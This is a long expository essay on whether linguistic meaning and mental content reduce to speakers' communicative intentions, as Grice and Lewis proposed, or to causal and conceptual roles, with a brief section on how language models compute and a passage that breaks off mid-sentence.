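# Can meaning and content be reduced to speakers' intentions or to causal and conceptual roles?

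## What reducing meaning or content would involve

In the theory of meaning, philosophers ask what words, sentences and thoughts mean, and what gives them those meanings. Two long-standing programmes try to answer the second question without taking meaning for granted. Intention-based semantics, which grew out of the British philosopher Paul Grice's work in the mid-twentieth century, explains the meaning of words by what speakers intend to communicate with them. Conceptual role semantics explains the meaning of thoughts, and in some versions of words too, by the part they play in reasoning, perception and action. Both programmes aim at a reduction, and much of the argument about them is over what a reduction must achieve.

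### Speaker meaning, linguistic meaning and content

Suppose Smith looks out of the window and says to a friend who is about to leave, "It is raining." Anyone who knows English knows that, whoever utters it, this sentence means that rain is falling at the time and place in question. This is its linguistic meaning. Speaker meaning is what a person means by an utterance on a particular occasion. If the friend has left her umbrella on the table, Smith probably also means that she should take it. The two kinds of meaning can differ widely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* gives the example of a resident of South Bend, Indiana, who is asked about the local weather and replies that South Bend is not exactly Hawaii. The sentence expresses the trivial fact that the two places are distinct, but the speaker means that the weather in South Bend is much worse.

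Smith also believes that it is raining, and would believe it even if he had said nothing. The content of his belief is what he believes. Beliefs can differ in content even when the sentences that express them have the same linguistic meaning. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions*, Ramirez wakes up in Madrid and, relying on yesterday's weather report, believes that it is raining, although the sun is out. Smith and Ramirez could express their beliefs with the same English sentence, but Smith's belief is true and Ramirez's is false, so they cannot believe the same thing.

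Philosophers usually stipulate that propositions are what different people can believe, doubt or hope in common, and that they are the primary bearers of truth and falsity. Beliefs, desires and intentions are propositional attitudes, or ways of being related to a proposition. For example, Smith believes that it is raining in London, and his neighbour may want that to be true. A belief has truth conditions, which are the ways the world must be for the belief to be true. A desire has satisfaction conditions instead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire.

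Truth conditions depend in turn on reference, the relation between an expression or a state and the thing it is about. "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" is true, but replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain" makes it false, because the two names refer to different men. But there is more to meaning than reference. Suppose, as in an example from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, that the animals with hearts ("cordates") are exactly the animals with kidneys ("renates"). Then the corresponding words in "All cordates are cordates" and "All cordates are renates" refer to the same things, yet the first sentence is trivial and the second is informative. Someone could believe the first and have no opinion about the second. A reduction must therefore explain both why a word refers to one thing rather than another and why two words that refer to the same things can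 differ in meaning.

### What an expression means and what makes it mean that

A semantic theory assigns meanings to the expressions of a language, and a metasemantic theory identifies the facts in virtue of which they have those meanings. The philosopher David Kaplan illustrated the difference with the word "ohsnay", which means snow in Pig Latin. That is a fact about what the word means, but the reason it means snow is a piece of history or sociology about the people who play with the language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a comparison with an anthropologist who studies table manners. She can describe which acts a community counts as rude, or she can ask how any community comes to have one set of manners rather than another, and a complete answer to the first question might leave her with no idea about the second.

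Intention-based semantics and conceptual role semantics, as understood here, are both metasemantic theories, which try to explain why expressions mean what they do. Linguists can work out how the meanings of "it", "is" and "raining" combine without settling whether either theory is correct. They can even hold that facts about meaning are primitive and that the metasemantic question has no informative answer.

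### Reduction and some weaker claims

A reduction of meaning or content is a non-circular account of what it is to have a meaning or content, in terms that mention neither. Explaining what Smith's thought means by saying what it is about would not count, because "about" also needs explaining.

A reduction need not report what ordinary speakers have in mind by "mean". Chemists who found that water is H2O were not analysing the concept of water. Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, traces how this point changed the Gricean programme. Grice and his early followers proposed necessary and sufficient conditions for meaning something, and their critics replied with imagined cases in which the conditions held but ordinary speakers would deny that anyone had meant anything. By the early 1980s Brian Loar and Stephen Schiffer, the two philosophers who did most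 to turn Grice's ideas into a reductive programme, had disowned conceptual analysis. Schiffer described the aim as reducing the content of marks and sounds to the content of psychological states. On this understanding, a mismatch with everyday usage counts less against a reduction than it seems to, but it still counts somewhat, because the reduction is false if its conditions can hold where no meaning of any kind is present.

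Harris would go further and stop treating the search for such conditions as the main task. He proposes to explain human communication the way biologists explain how signals pass between neurons, by finding the parts of the system and showing how they work together. These parts include the abilities to infer other people's mental states and to plan. This is a kind of reductive explanation, and probably an easier one to test. But even an entirely correct account of how humans communicate could leave open whether something built differently could mean anything.

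Several claims sound like reductions but are weaker. One is that intentions are necessary for meaning. Hardly anyone denies that if erosion had cut the shapes of English words into a cliff in a world that never contained a thinking creature, the shapes would mean nothing. But even if meaning requires intentions, it may not consist in them, just as a fire in a hearth requires oxygen but does not consist in it.

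Intentions or roles could help select among meanings without meaning being reducible to them. When Smith says "That is heavy" in a room full of boxes, his intention may help settle which box he is talking about. It can do so because "that" already works in English as a word for picking out something in the speaker's situation, and Smith's intention on this occasion does not explain why the word works that way. Similarly, a person's inferences can show whether she is using "bank" for a river's edge or a business, given that the word has both meanings. A reduction would have to explain the meanings that an account of selection presupposes.

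The claim that meaning depends on physical facts is harder to tell apart from reduction. Philosophers often state it in terms of supervenience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), one set of properties supervenes on another when no two things can differ in the first without differing in the second. If a forger copied El Greco's *View of Toledo* molecule for molecule, her canvas would have the same arrangement of colours and shapes, because those supervene on the canvas's microphysical properties, but it could differ in price and author. Similarly, one might hold that two physically identical worlds could not differ in what anyone in them means or thinks.

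Every reduction of meaning to physical facts requires supervenience of this sort, but supervenience may hold without any reduction. For example, a law of physics ties the electrical conductivity of metals to their thermal conductivity, so neither can vary without the other, but conducting electricity is not the same as conducting heat. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* records an early worry that supervenience might only indicate that one thing determines another, rather than being the determination itself. So a philosopher can hold that the physical facts fix all the facts about meaning and still deny that meaning can be defined in physical terms. The failure of a reduction would not by itself show that meaning is outside the natural world.

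### The two-stage programme

The most ambitious plan for a reduction has two stages. The first explains language in terms of thought: words and sentences mean what they do because of what speakers mean by them, and speakers mean what they do because of their communicative intentions. These are, roughly, intentions to affect an audience partly through the audience's recognising those very intentions. The second stage explains the contents of thoughts, including those intentions, in terms of something that does not involve content, such as causal role. The Open University's *Language and thought* calls this the Gricean Programme and adds that Grice himself was not committed to all of it. Supporters find the plan attractive partly because they think science would be incomplete if it left out representation, and partly because they find a notion easier to trust if it has a place in science.

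The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives some reasons to start with thought rather than language: thinking creatures seem to have evolved before systems of communication, infants show fairly sophisticated cognition before they speak, and some animals that think may lead solitary lives. These are good reasons to doubt that all content comes from language, but weaker reasons to think that none does, since it is hard to see how anyone could have beliefs about inflation or copyright without words.

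The first stage would leave the content of intentions unexplained. Smith intends his friend to believe that it is raining, and the clause "that it is raining" specifies a content. If the sentence gets its meaning from intentions like Smith's, we still need to explain what makes his intention concern rain. Functionalism is the usual starting point for an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) defines it as the doctrine that what makes a state a belief, a desire or a pain is the role it plays in the system it belongs to, not what the system is made of. A state of neurons and a state of silicon could both be the belief that it will rain if each had the right causes and effects.

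There is an obvious threat of circularity here. The belief that it will rain disposes Smith to take an umbrella only if he wants to stay dry, and wanting is another mental state. The American philosopher David Lewis, who built on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, showed how to define such states together. One writes down a theory of how they interact, replaces each mental term with a variable, and says that there are states which fit the pattern. A toy version for rain would be:

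∃x∃y (the sight of dark clouds tends to cause x, and x and y together tend to cause umbrella-taking)

The formula contains no mental words. A real theory would have many more clauses, and its formula would simultaneously define all the mental states the theory mentions.

The technique removes one circularity, but it does not yet show that roles fix contents. The belief x could be that rain is coming, that water is about to fall from the sky, or just that umbrellas are useful under dark clouds. More clauses would rule out some of these candidates. The second stage has to establish which causes and effects belong in the clauses, and whether adding clauses would ever leave only one candidate. Conceptual role semantics is one attempt to do so.

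A representation's vehicle is distinct from its content. The vehicle is the physical item that has the content, such as a line of ink, a burst of sound, or the firing of a group of neurons. In the written sentence "It is raining", the vehicle is a string of letters and the content is that it is raining. A neuroscientist could describe a pattern of firing in full without saying what, if anything, it represents.

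The information a vehicle carries might explain its content. Smoke carries information about fire, tree rings about the tree's age, and certain spots about measles. Grice called this natural meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it leaves no room for falsehood: if smoke means fire in this sense, then there was a fire. But thoughts can be false, as when Ramirez's belief represents Madrid as rainy on a sunny morning. Any account that builds content out of causes or information must therefore explain how a state can have a content that its actual cause does not match. It must do so without relying on the notion of a mistake, which already presupposes that the state represents something.

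### If one or both stages fail

The stages are logically independent, so an objection to one need not apply to the other. Suppose that causal role fixes the contents of thoughts, but that communicative intentions do not explain the meanings of words. Linguistic meaning might still be reducible. Perhaps the mind pairs each word with a mental representation and the word takes on its content, or perhaps the word's use fixes its meaning directly. The philosopher Paul Horwich has defended a view of the second kind, on which "and" means what it does because people are disposed to accept certain inferences that contain it. Grice could even be right about speaker meaning and wrong only in using it to explain what words mean.

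If only the second stage fails, words still get their meaning from thoughts, but causal role does not explain the contents of thoughts. Those contents might instead be explained by a state's causes, the information it carries or its biological function. Even if none of these works, the first stage would have reduced two problems to one. In *Speaker Reference and Cognitive Architecture*, Harris (2017) argues that the first stage has more modest benefits too. In Lewis Carroll's story, Humpty Dumpty tries and fails to mean "there's a nice knock-down argument" by "there's glory for you". On the intentionalist explanation, he fails because a rational speaker cannot intend a listener to recognise something for which he knows he has given her no evidence. This explanation does not depend on reducing psychology to physics. Anita Avramides goes further in *Meaning and mind*, where she defends Grice's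 method of analysis but rejects the reductive reading of it altogether.

If both stages failed, this route to a reduction would fail, but several positions would remain open. One could take facts about meaning and content as basic. One could also follow the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who explained belief and meaning together, as whatever assignment makes a speaker's beliefs and utterances come out true as far as possible. The weaker claims about necessity, selection and dependence would be unaffected, because none of them requires a reduction.

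### How a language model works

Both programmes bear on large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model of this kind splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. A series of layers then computes new vectors from these, so that the vector at each position also reflects the tokens before it. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights, often many billions of numbers, determine how each layer computes and normally stay fixed while the model is in use. From the final vector the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are set by training, in which an algorithm runs the model on a vast body of existing text and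 adjusts them slightly to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This makes the model assign higher probabilities to the right tokens. Developers then usually train the model further on sample answers, on people's ratings of its replies and on tasks with checkable results. An engineer can describe the whole computation without using any semantic terms. The activations are candidate vehicles of content, but that description doesn't settle whether they have any.

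## The case for explaining language through speakers' intentions

Before Grice, one natural way to explain meaning was by what signs regularly cause. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson proposed, roughly, that a sign means something if it tends to produce some attitude in hearers and tends to result from that attitude in speakers, because of conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) thought this hopeless. People who see a man putting on a tail coat tend to conclude that he is going to a dance, but putting on a tail coat does not mean that one is going to a dance. Stevenson could exclude this case by stressing the words "in communication", but communication was part of what he needed to explain. His theory also covered only what a sign means in general, not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Grice suspected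 that what a speaker means on an occasion was more basic, so he started there.

### Grice's analysis

Suppose that Ana is driving through a well-lit town at night and sees Ben's car coming towards her with its headlights off. She flashes her own. Drivers in this town have no code for this, and neither Ana nor Ben has seen anyone do it before. Nevertheless, Ben works out what she is getting at and switches his lights on. It is natural to say that by flashing her lights Ana meant that Ben's lights were off. The British philosopher Strawson (1964), in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts*, separated Grice's analysis into three intentions. Applied to Ana, they are:

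1. that Ben come to believe that his lights are off;
2. that Ben recognise intention 1;
3. that Ben's recognition of intention 1 be at least part of his reason for believing that his lights are off.

The flashes alone are poor evidence about Ben's lights, because a loose wire in Ana's car could have caused them. Ben has to assume that she flashed on purpose, work out what a stranger could want him to believe at that moment, and reason that she probably wouldn't bother unless it were true.

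Grice arrived at the clauses by considering cases that a simpler analysis would wrongly count as meaning something. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder intends the detective to believe that its owner is the murderer, but he does not mean that the owner is the murderer. The second clause excludes this case because the man's plan depends on the detective not noticing his intention. The third clause excludes cases like Herod's. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he wants her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions. Grice counted this as openly letting someone know something, which is different from telling them. A photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X would make Mr X suspicious even if he came across it by accident, whereas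 a drawing of the same scene would do so only if he thought the person who drew it was informing him of something and not just doodling. If Ana had held up a mirror in which Ben could see his own dark headlamps, that would have been closer to showing him the photograph.

Herod's case is less clear than the handkerchief case. If Salome had just asked whether the executioner had done his work, many people would say that Herod told her by having the head brought in. So the third clause is probably the least secure.

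The intended effect can be an action rather than a belief. A policeman who waves at a car means that the driver should stop, whereas one who simply stands in its way need not mean anything. But some effects do not count. Grice imagined someone who blushes whenever he recognises that a special grunt is intended to make him blush. Grice thought the grunt still means nothing, because recognising the intention must give the audience a reason to respond, and here it merely causes the blush. Later effects do not count either. If Ana hopes that Ben will avoid a fine once he knows about his lights, that is not part of what she means.

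Grice denied that his account filled our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", though all this may seem a lot for a driver to have in mind in half a second. He held that we judge speakers' intentions much as we judge the intentions behind other actions. A man who has just put a cigarette in his mouth and reaches into his pocket probably intends to find a light, even if no such plan has passed through his mind.

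### Hidden intentions and mutual knowledge

Strawson accepted that communication depends on intentions of this kind, but he described, in abstract terms, a case in which all three are present and nobody is communicating. Jacob (2011), in *Meaning, intentionality and communication*, illustrates it with an example borrowed from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. A woman wants a man to help her mend her hair-drier, but she is reluctant to ask. She knows that he is watching her and that he does not realise she knows. So she lays out the pieces and makes a show of struggling with them. She expects him to see that the show is for his benefit and that she intends him to believe she needs help. She also expects him to reason that she would not want him to believe this unless it were true, and to believe it for that reason.

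She has all three intentions, but she has not asked him for help or told him that she needs it. Her scheme depends on his thinking that she does not know she is being watched. Strawson concluded that a speaker must also have a fourth intention, that the audience recognise the second. He did not claim that four were enough, and they are not enough in a more elaborate version of the story, where the woman wants the man to recognise her second intention but conceals that she wants this. A fifth intention would exclude that story, but not a still more elaborate one. Such stories soon become very hard to follow, but there seems to be no principled place to stop adding intentions, and nobody could form infinitely many intentions one at a time.

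Stephen Schiffer answered this in his 1972 book *Meaning* by requiring that the speaker's intention be mutually known to the speaker and the audience. Two people mutually know something when each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. Ana's flashing meets this requirement because she and Ben are in plain view of each other and neither is hiding anything. In the hair-drier story, the man knows what the woman intends, and she knows that he knows, but he does not know that she knows that he knows, so her intention is not mutually known.

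This seems to replace one infinite series with a less worrying one. Knowing something does not require a separate act of thought. Most people know that no giraffe has ever been prime minister, for example, without ever having considered it. Schiffer also argued that a finite situation can generate the whole series. If two people sit facing each other with a lit candle between them, each sees the candle, sees that the other is facing it with open eyes, and knows that anyone in that position would know what she herself knows. From this, each could work out as many steps of the series as she wanted.

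Sperber and Wilson objected, as Jacob reports, that people who mutually know something are supposed to know that they do, and it is hard to see how they could ever establish this. They replaced knowledge with a weaker notion, manifestness. A fact is manifest to a person at a given time if she can then represent it and accept it as true. On their account, a communicator intends to make it mutually manifest that she intends to inform her audience of something. A simpler repair would require only that the speaker not intend to mislead the audience about any intention she relies on. It matters little to the reduction which repair is best, because all of them use only psychological notions and none relies on what any word means.

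Some of the clauses may also be too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who reminds a friend of an appointment need not think the friend has stopped believing she has one, and someone who states the conclusion of an argument wants her audience to believe it because of the argument. A defender could say that the person giving the reminder intends her friend to call the appointment to mind, but philosophers still disagree about whether any descendant of Grice's analysis can cover every case.

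### From speaker meaning to linguistic meaning

The British Academy's memoir of the philosopher, *Paul Grice*, records that he wanted his analysis of speaker meaning to make no essential reference to language or other conventional devices. He could then use it to explain linguistic meaning without circularity.

Suppose Ana's idea catches on. Ben flashes at the next driver he sees without lights, that driver does the same, and after a few months people flash partly because they expect other drivers to have seen the signal before. In that town, two flashes now mean that the other driver's lights are off. If Carl produces the signal by knocking the lever with his sleeve, it still has that meaning even though he means nothing by it, which illustrates on a small scale how linguistic meaning differs from speaker meaning.

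In 1957 Grice offered what he called a first shot at defining the second kind of meaning, in terms of what people generally intend to bring about with an utterance. The linguist Simons (2016), in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record*, gives a simplified form of Grice's later definition. An utterance type X means that p in a group if at least some members have a procedure of uttering X when they want an audience to believe that p, and they keep up the procedure on the assumption that at least some other members have it, or have had it. Simons stresses that this does not let each speaker decide what her words mean. If someone says "I am allergic to cat hair" and wants her listener to believe that she is allergic to dog hair, her sentence is still about cats, because its meaning depends on the practice of a whole community.

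The definition leaves open what makes many people's habits into a shared practice. Convention is the obvious candidate, but it brings a problem that Quine had pressed. If conventions are agreements, the people who set up the first language must have agreed on it without having a language to agree in. David Lewis showed that conventions can do without agreements, because expectations can support each other. In "Languages and Language" (1975) he counted a regularity in a population's behaviour or beliefs as a convention when, exceptions aside:

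1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone believes that the others conform;
3. this belief gives everyone a good reason to conform too;
4. people generally prefer that everyone conform, rather than everyone but a few;
5. some other regularity could have served instead;
6. all of this is common knowledge, which is close to Schiffer's mutual knowledge.

Driving on the left in Britain meets these conditions, but eating does not, because people would have good reason to eat regardless of what they believed about others.

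Lewis then had to say what people who share a language have a convention to do. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his answer as a synthesis of two ideas of language. In the abstract, a language is a function L that assigns a proposition L(s) to each sentence s, and s is true in L if that proposition is true. There are endlessly many such languages, almost all of which nobody has ever used. A population uses L when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in L. Being truthful in L means trying never to utter sentences that are not true in L, and being trusting in L means believing that other people are being truthful in it.

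Take a fishing village whose only sentences are two flags. Here are two of the possible languages:

L₁(red) = the tide is rising; L₁(green) = the tide is falling

L₂(red) = the tide is falling; L₂(green) = the tide is rising

The people on the quay raise the red flag only when they believe that the tide is rising, and crews who see it come to believe the same. They treat the green flag in the corresponding way. They are therefore truthful and trusting in L₁. If their language were L₂, their signals would regularly be false. The practice also meets Lewis's other conditions. The crews have reason to rely on the red flag because the people on the quay use it for a rising tide, and the people on the quay have reason to use it that way because the crews will rely on it. Everyone wants the practice to continue, the colours would have worked just as well swapped, and everyone knows all this. So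 the village uses L₁, and the red flag there means that the tide is rising.

Someone who raises the red flag at the wrong time as a prank deceives the crews but doesn't change what the flag means. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, allows for this by requiring only that speakers ordinarily believe what they utter. Sentences that nobody ever utters are much harder to account for.

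Schwarz notes in *Language Use Without Trust* that Lewis's earlier book, *Convention*, required only truthfulness, and wonders whether Lewis had a good reason to add trust. The flag example suggests one. A man on the quay has little reason to be truthful just because the others there are. His main reason is that the crews will believe him, so a convention that covers only the people raising the flags leaves out the crews' trust, which helps sustain it.

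Lewis's conditions concern beliefs and preferences, not the communicative intentions that Grice described. But the two accounts are easy to combine. One could say that the villagers have a convention of raising the red flag only when they mean by it that the tide is rising. Either way, the account explains what the flag means in terms of what the villagers think and want.

### Why think that intentions come first?

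Nothing about the sound of "fire" connects it with fire. The French "feu" works just as well, and the villagers could have swapped their flags. Some philosophers describe this in terms of intentionality, the power of something to be about something else. Jacob explains that Grice, Jerry Fodor, John Haugeland and John Searle held that thoughts have intentionality in their own right, whereas sentences have it only because people use them to express thoughts.

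By itself, the fact that sounds have no meaning of their own supports only a modest version of intention-based semantics. On this version, which the philosopher Emma Borg distinguishes from the full reduction, words can mean something only if intentional agents use them. Almost everyone can accept this, and can add that only convention makes the string "apple" mean apple and not banana. The full reduction makes the much stronger claim that linguistic meaning consists in speakers' intentions and the conventions built on them. Someone who accepts only the modest version could still hold that thought and language depend on each other, or that "apple" means what it does because of rules for its use.

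A better argument for the stronger claim is that people can communicate before they share a language. Ana and Ben did so with a pair of headlights, and travellers do so by pointing and miming. Even people who share a language often mean things that are not determined by convention. Strawson made this point against J. L. Austin, who had held that acts such as warning, ordering and promising are essentially conventional. Some such acts clearly are conventional, as when a jury foreman says "guilty". But when someone warns a skater by saying that the ice over there is very thin, the words are a warning partly because of what the speaker intends, and no convention makes them one.

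These cases show that people can mean some things without conventions, but not that they could mean everything that way. It is hard to imagine miming that inflation fell slightly in the last quarter. The programme's defenders can reply that language could have grown in steps, as simple signals became conventional, the conventions let people form and reveal more complicated intentions, and these led to further conventions. The reply is not circular, but it implies that the intentions behind most actual speech could not exist without a language already in place.

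The programme's supporters also hope to bring meaning within psychology. Schiffer once hoped to carry the explanation down to physics, though he later gave up the project. As Harris points out, if speaker meaning consists in having certain intentions, then understanding a speaker draws on the same ability we use to work out why someone is running for a bus. Harris also gives an example from logic. Suppose you tell a friend to buy you a drink, point out that he can't do so without going to the bar, and conclude by telling him to go to the bar. This sounds like a valid argument. But logicians usually call an argument valid when the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion, and orders are neither true nor false. Harris suggests that an imperative's meaning is the intention that speakers characteristically use it to produce. The argument then sounds valid because it would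 be irrational to intend to buy the drink, believe that this requires going to the bar, and not intend to go. One successful explanation of this sort gives linguists a reason to take intentions seriously, though it doesn't establish that meaning can be reduced to them.

Simons also argues from how children learn to speak, in reply to Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone, who reverse Grice's order of explanation. On their view, a speaker's most basic intention in using a sentence is to contribute whatever meaning the grammar gives it, so such intentions presuppose conventions. A child learning her first language has no conventions to start from. She can see what is happening when an adult says a new word, but that leaves open which of the many things in view the word is for.

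The experiments that Simons describes suggest that children learn what a new word means by working out what the speaker intends. When 18-month-olds are playing with an unfamiliar toy and hear an adult say "Look, a modi!", they check what the adult is looking at and take the word to name that. In another study, an adult told two-year-olds that she was going to "plunk" Big Bird. She then did one thing to the toy on purpose and another apparently by accident, saying "whoops". The children took "plunk" to name the deliberate action. They could not have matched the word to what they were seeing when they heard it, because the action had not happened yet.

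Simons concludes that speakers' intentions can be identified without relying on the conventions for the words they use. She considers the objection that children use intentions only as a clue to the conventions, assuming that adults follow them. She doubts that young children have any idea of a convention. Even if they did, she argues, they could learn the convention in this way only if the intention were enough to settle what the word means.

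This is a strong reply to Lepore and Stone, but it gives the reduction weaker support. People often learn about one thing from another that does not explain it, as when a doctor infers an infection from a fever. The adult who announced that she would "plunk" Big Bird was already speaking English, so her intention may have depended on conventions for the other words in her sentence. The experiments also show only that children can tell what a speaker is referring to or trying to do, but Grice's analysis requires intentions about the recognition of intentions. Some developmental evidence suggests that children begin to talk before they can handle thoughts that complicated.

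## Objections to reducing linguistic meaning to intentions

To reduce meaning to intentions, intention-based semantics needs three claims, which could fail separately, though some failures are easier to repair than others. The first is that nobody means anything without a communicative intention (necessity). The second is that intentions, together with the conventions built on them, are enough to give words their meanings (sufficiency). The third is that what speakers intend can be explained without mentioning what words mean (priority).

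### Meaning something without an audience to convince

Suppose a student writes in an exam that the Battle of Waterloo took place in 1815. She means that it did, but she doesn't intend the examiner to come to believe it, because he already knows it and wouldn't take her word for it. Grice later dealt with such cases by changing the intended effect, so that the student intends the examiner to think that she believes it. A similar change covers reminders.

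These changes do not help when the speaker has no audience. In *Three Mistakes About Semantic Intentions*, Devitt points to people who muse aloud, make notes or try out a line for a poem. He also describes a man who is bored by small talk, so he makes his remarks as oblique as he can and looks forward to watching his listener miss the point. Harris discusses people who beg the sky not to rain, mutter at their cars or talk to themselves silently. Most of these people seem to mean something.

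Harris also sets out the usual replies: the diarist is writing to her future self, the man who mutters at his car has briefly lapsed into irrationality, and someone who rehearses a speech only pretends to mean it, just as someone who practises the footwork of a dance is not yet dancing. Each reply fits some of the cases, but Devitt asks why anyone should want to save the requirement. On his view, a speaker means that p because she expresses the thought that p, and people express thoughts for many reasons besides communicating them. This covers the poet and the bored man without assuming that either intends to be understood. Devitt admits that he can say little about what expressing a thought is and leaves that to psychologists who study how people produce speech. He also has to limit expressing a thought to intentional acts, since a guest's face can express her belief that the company is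 dull without her meaning anything by it.

People also write to find out what they think. The finished sentence may be more precise than anything the writer had in mind when she began, which is a problem for the view that what she means by it depends on her intention. Harris suggests a possible explanation, in which one mental system plans what to communicate and another puts the plan into words. If the plan is vague, the language system chooses more or less arbitrarily among the words that fit. The writer then reads the result much as she would read someone else's sentence, and sometimes prefers it to her original thought. Harris calls this speculative, but there is evidence for part of it. People often remember a string of numbers by silently repeating it, and they do worse if they have to say an irrelevant syllable aloud at the same time. This suggests that silent and spoken speech share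 some mechanisms.

Harris's model explains how the system we use for talking to others can also serve us when we are alone. But the explanation allows solitary speakers to have intentions other than communicative ones, such as to pretend or to remember. So communicative intentions are probably not necessary for speaker meaning, unless we deny that diarists and poets mean anything by their words.

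This does less damage to the account of linguistic meaning. A diarist's words could mean what they do in English because of how English speakers use them with each other, just as the flashes Carl produced with his sleeve had a meaning because of what other drivers do. Refuting that account would require a language that nobody uses to communicate. Brian Loar, who had done much for the reductive programme, came to think he could not rule out such a language. He retreated to the claim that speakers' intentions, together with other psychological facts, determine what words mean in a community, and conceded that this was "perhaps not terribly exciting".

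### Children who talk before they understand belief

On Grice's analysis, meaning something requires intending one's audience to believe something, so anyone who means something must be able to think about other people's beliefs. Two-year-olds seem to mean things by what they say, but many experiments suggest that they can't think about beliefs in the way this requires.

In the original experiment, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children heard about a boy called Maxi who puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The children then had to point to where Maxi would look for it. None of those aged three to four got this right in both of the stories they heard, compared with 57 per cent of those aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine. Psychologists have since tried many variations.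 According to Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, children systematically fail when they are younger and start to succeed some time after their fourth birthday.

In 1985 Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave a similar test to 20 autistic children whose average verbal ability was that of a typical five-year-old, and 16 failed. The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Peter Pagin later argued that autistic people who speak competently but fail such tests are a problem for Grice's account. They may be a bigger problem than the two-year-olds, because Griceans can't set their speech aside as a developmental stage. But autistic people differ greatly, and some pass such tests.

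It is not clear what failing the test shows. According to Westra, empiricists think that children acquire the concept of belief at around four, whereas nativists think that they have it earlier and fail because of something else about the test. Hansen (2010) proposes that the logic of conversations about mental states explains the failures. A three-year-old might, for example, take the experimenter to be asking where Maxi should look if he wants his chocolate.

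The nativists' most striking evidence came from infants. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer when an adult reached for a toy in its new hiding place, although she had not seen it move there. The infants seemed to have expected her to reach for the old hiding place. Other laboratories have since tried to repeat this and similar findings, with mixed results and some clear failures, so a defence of Grice should not rely on these findings.

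A safer reply is that simpler intentions are enough. Suppose a one-year-old keeps pointing at a dog until her father looks at it. She wants him to attend to the dog, and perhaps to do so because he notices that she wants him to. This requires some grasp of attention and desire, but no understanding that people can have false beliefs. *Teleosemantics and the puzzles of early human social cognition* reports that the philosopher Ruth Millikan also credits young children with understanding that a speaker's act has a goal. But Millikan adds that understanding speech is normally an extended form of perception, which requires no thought about the speaker's intentions. If so, Grice was also wrong about listeners. *Understanding Assertion* likewise uses the research on false belief to argue that dispositions give a better explanation of how children learn to make assertions than the intention-based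 accounts of Lewis and Davidson do.

A three-year-old who says that there is a dog outside seems to mean exactly what her father would mean by the same words. If a simple intention is enough for her, it is hard to see why he should need an elaborate one. A defender can answer that adults usually do have the elaborate intention, and that it explains things that only older speakers do well, such as hinting and being ironic. Harris takes a position of this kind, holding that recognising intentions is central to human communication and that this could be true even if children learn language by an entirely separate mechanism. That is reasonable as psychology, but it gives up the claim that all speaker meaning consists in meeting Grice's conditions. The evidence from children therefore counts against the claim that those conditions are necessary for speaker meaning. It does not show that Grice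 was wrong about what "dog" means in English, because that could depend on what adults do with the word.

### Sentences that nobody has used

Lewis held that a population's language is the one in which its members have a convention of truthfulness and trust. But almost all of the infinitely many sentences of English are too long for anyone to use. Suppose that the fishing village starts using pennants to advertise its catch. Three pennants mean that three barrels of herring are for sale, four mean that four are, and so on. The mast has room for only twenty, so nobody has ever flown more than that, or ever will. Here are two languages that the village might be using:

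S(n pennants) = n barrels are for sale

B(n pennants) = n barrels are for sale, if n is 20 or less; the harbour is on fire, if n is more than 20

The villagers never fly twenty-one pennants, so they never fly them falsely in either language, and nobody expects them to. They are therefore truthful and trusting in both S and B, and Lewis's account gives no reason to say that they use S.

Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, credits this problem to Schiffer and recalls that he first tried to solve it by redefining trust. A person trusts a language L with respect to a sentence s to the extent that, by her own estimate of the probabilities, this ratio is greater than 1:

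P(someone utters s, given that s is true in L) / P(someone utters s, given that s is false in L)

The ratio can be greater than 1 even if both probabilities are tiny, as long as neither is zero. John Hawthorne objected that for some unused sentences both probabilities are zero. Lewis disagreed. If you had to bet that someone would utter either a certain thousand-word sentence or a certain million-word one, you would bet on the shorter. In general, the longer a sentence is, the less likely you would think it is to be uttered. That would make no sense if the probabilities were zero beyond some length.

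Lewis nevertheless decided that the new definition did not help. If you heard someone utter an enormously long sentence, full of clauses within clauses, you would suppose that he was filibustering, trying to win a bet or raving, not that he was trying to tell you something true. You should therefore expect people to be about as likely to utter the sentence if it is false as if it is true, so the ratio will be close to 1 whichever language L is.

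Lewis's final answer was extrapolation. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences that people use, those meanings fix the rules of the language, and the rules fix the meanings of all the other sentences. But many different sets of rules agree about everything people have said so far, a difficulty that Saul Kripke had made famous in a book on Wittgenstein. Lewis replied that some grammars are "straight", including any that a linguist would actually propose, and others are "bent", and that extrapolating means carrying on with straight rules. His example of a bent grammar is an ordinary grammar of English with an extra rule that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times means that God is great. In the village, S is straight and B is bent, so the villagers use S. The part of English that people use is large and varied, and Lewis thought it reasonable to hope that all the straight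 grammars that fit it would agree about the rest.

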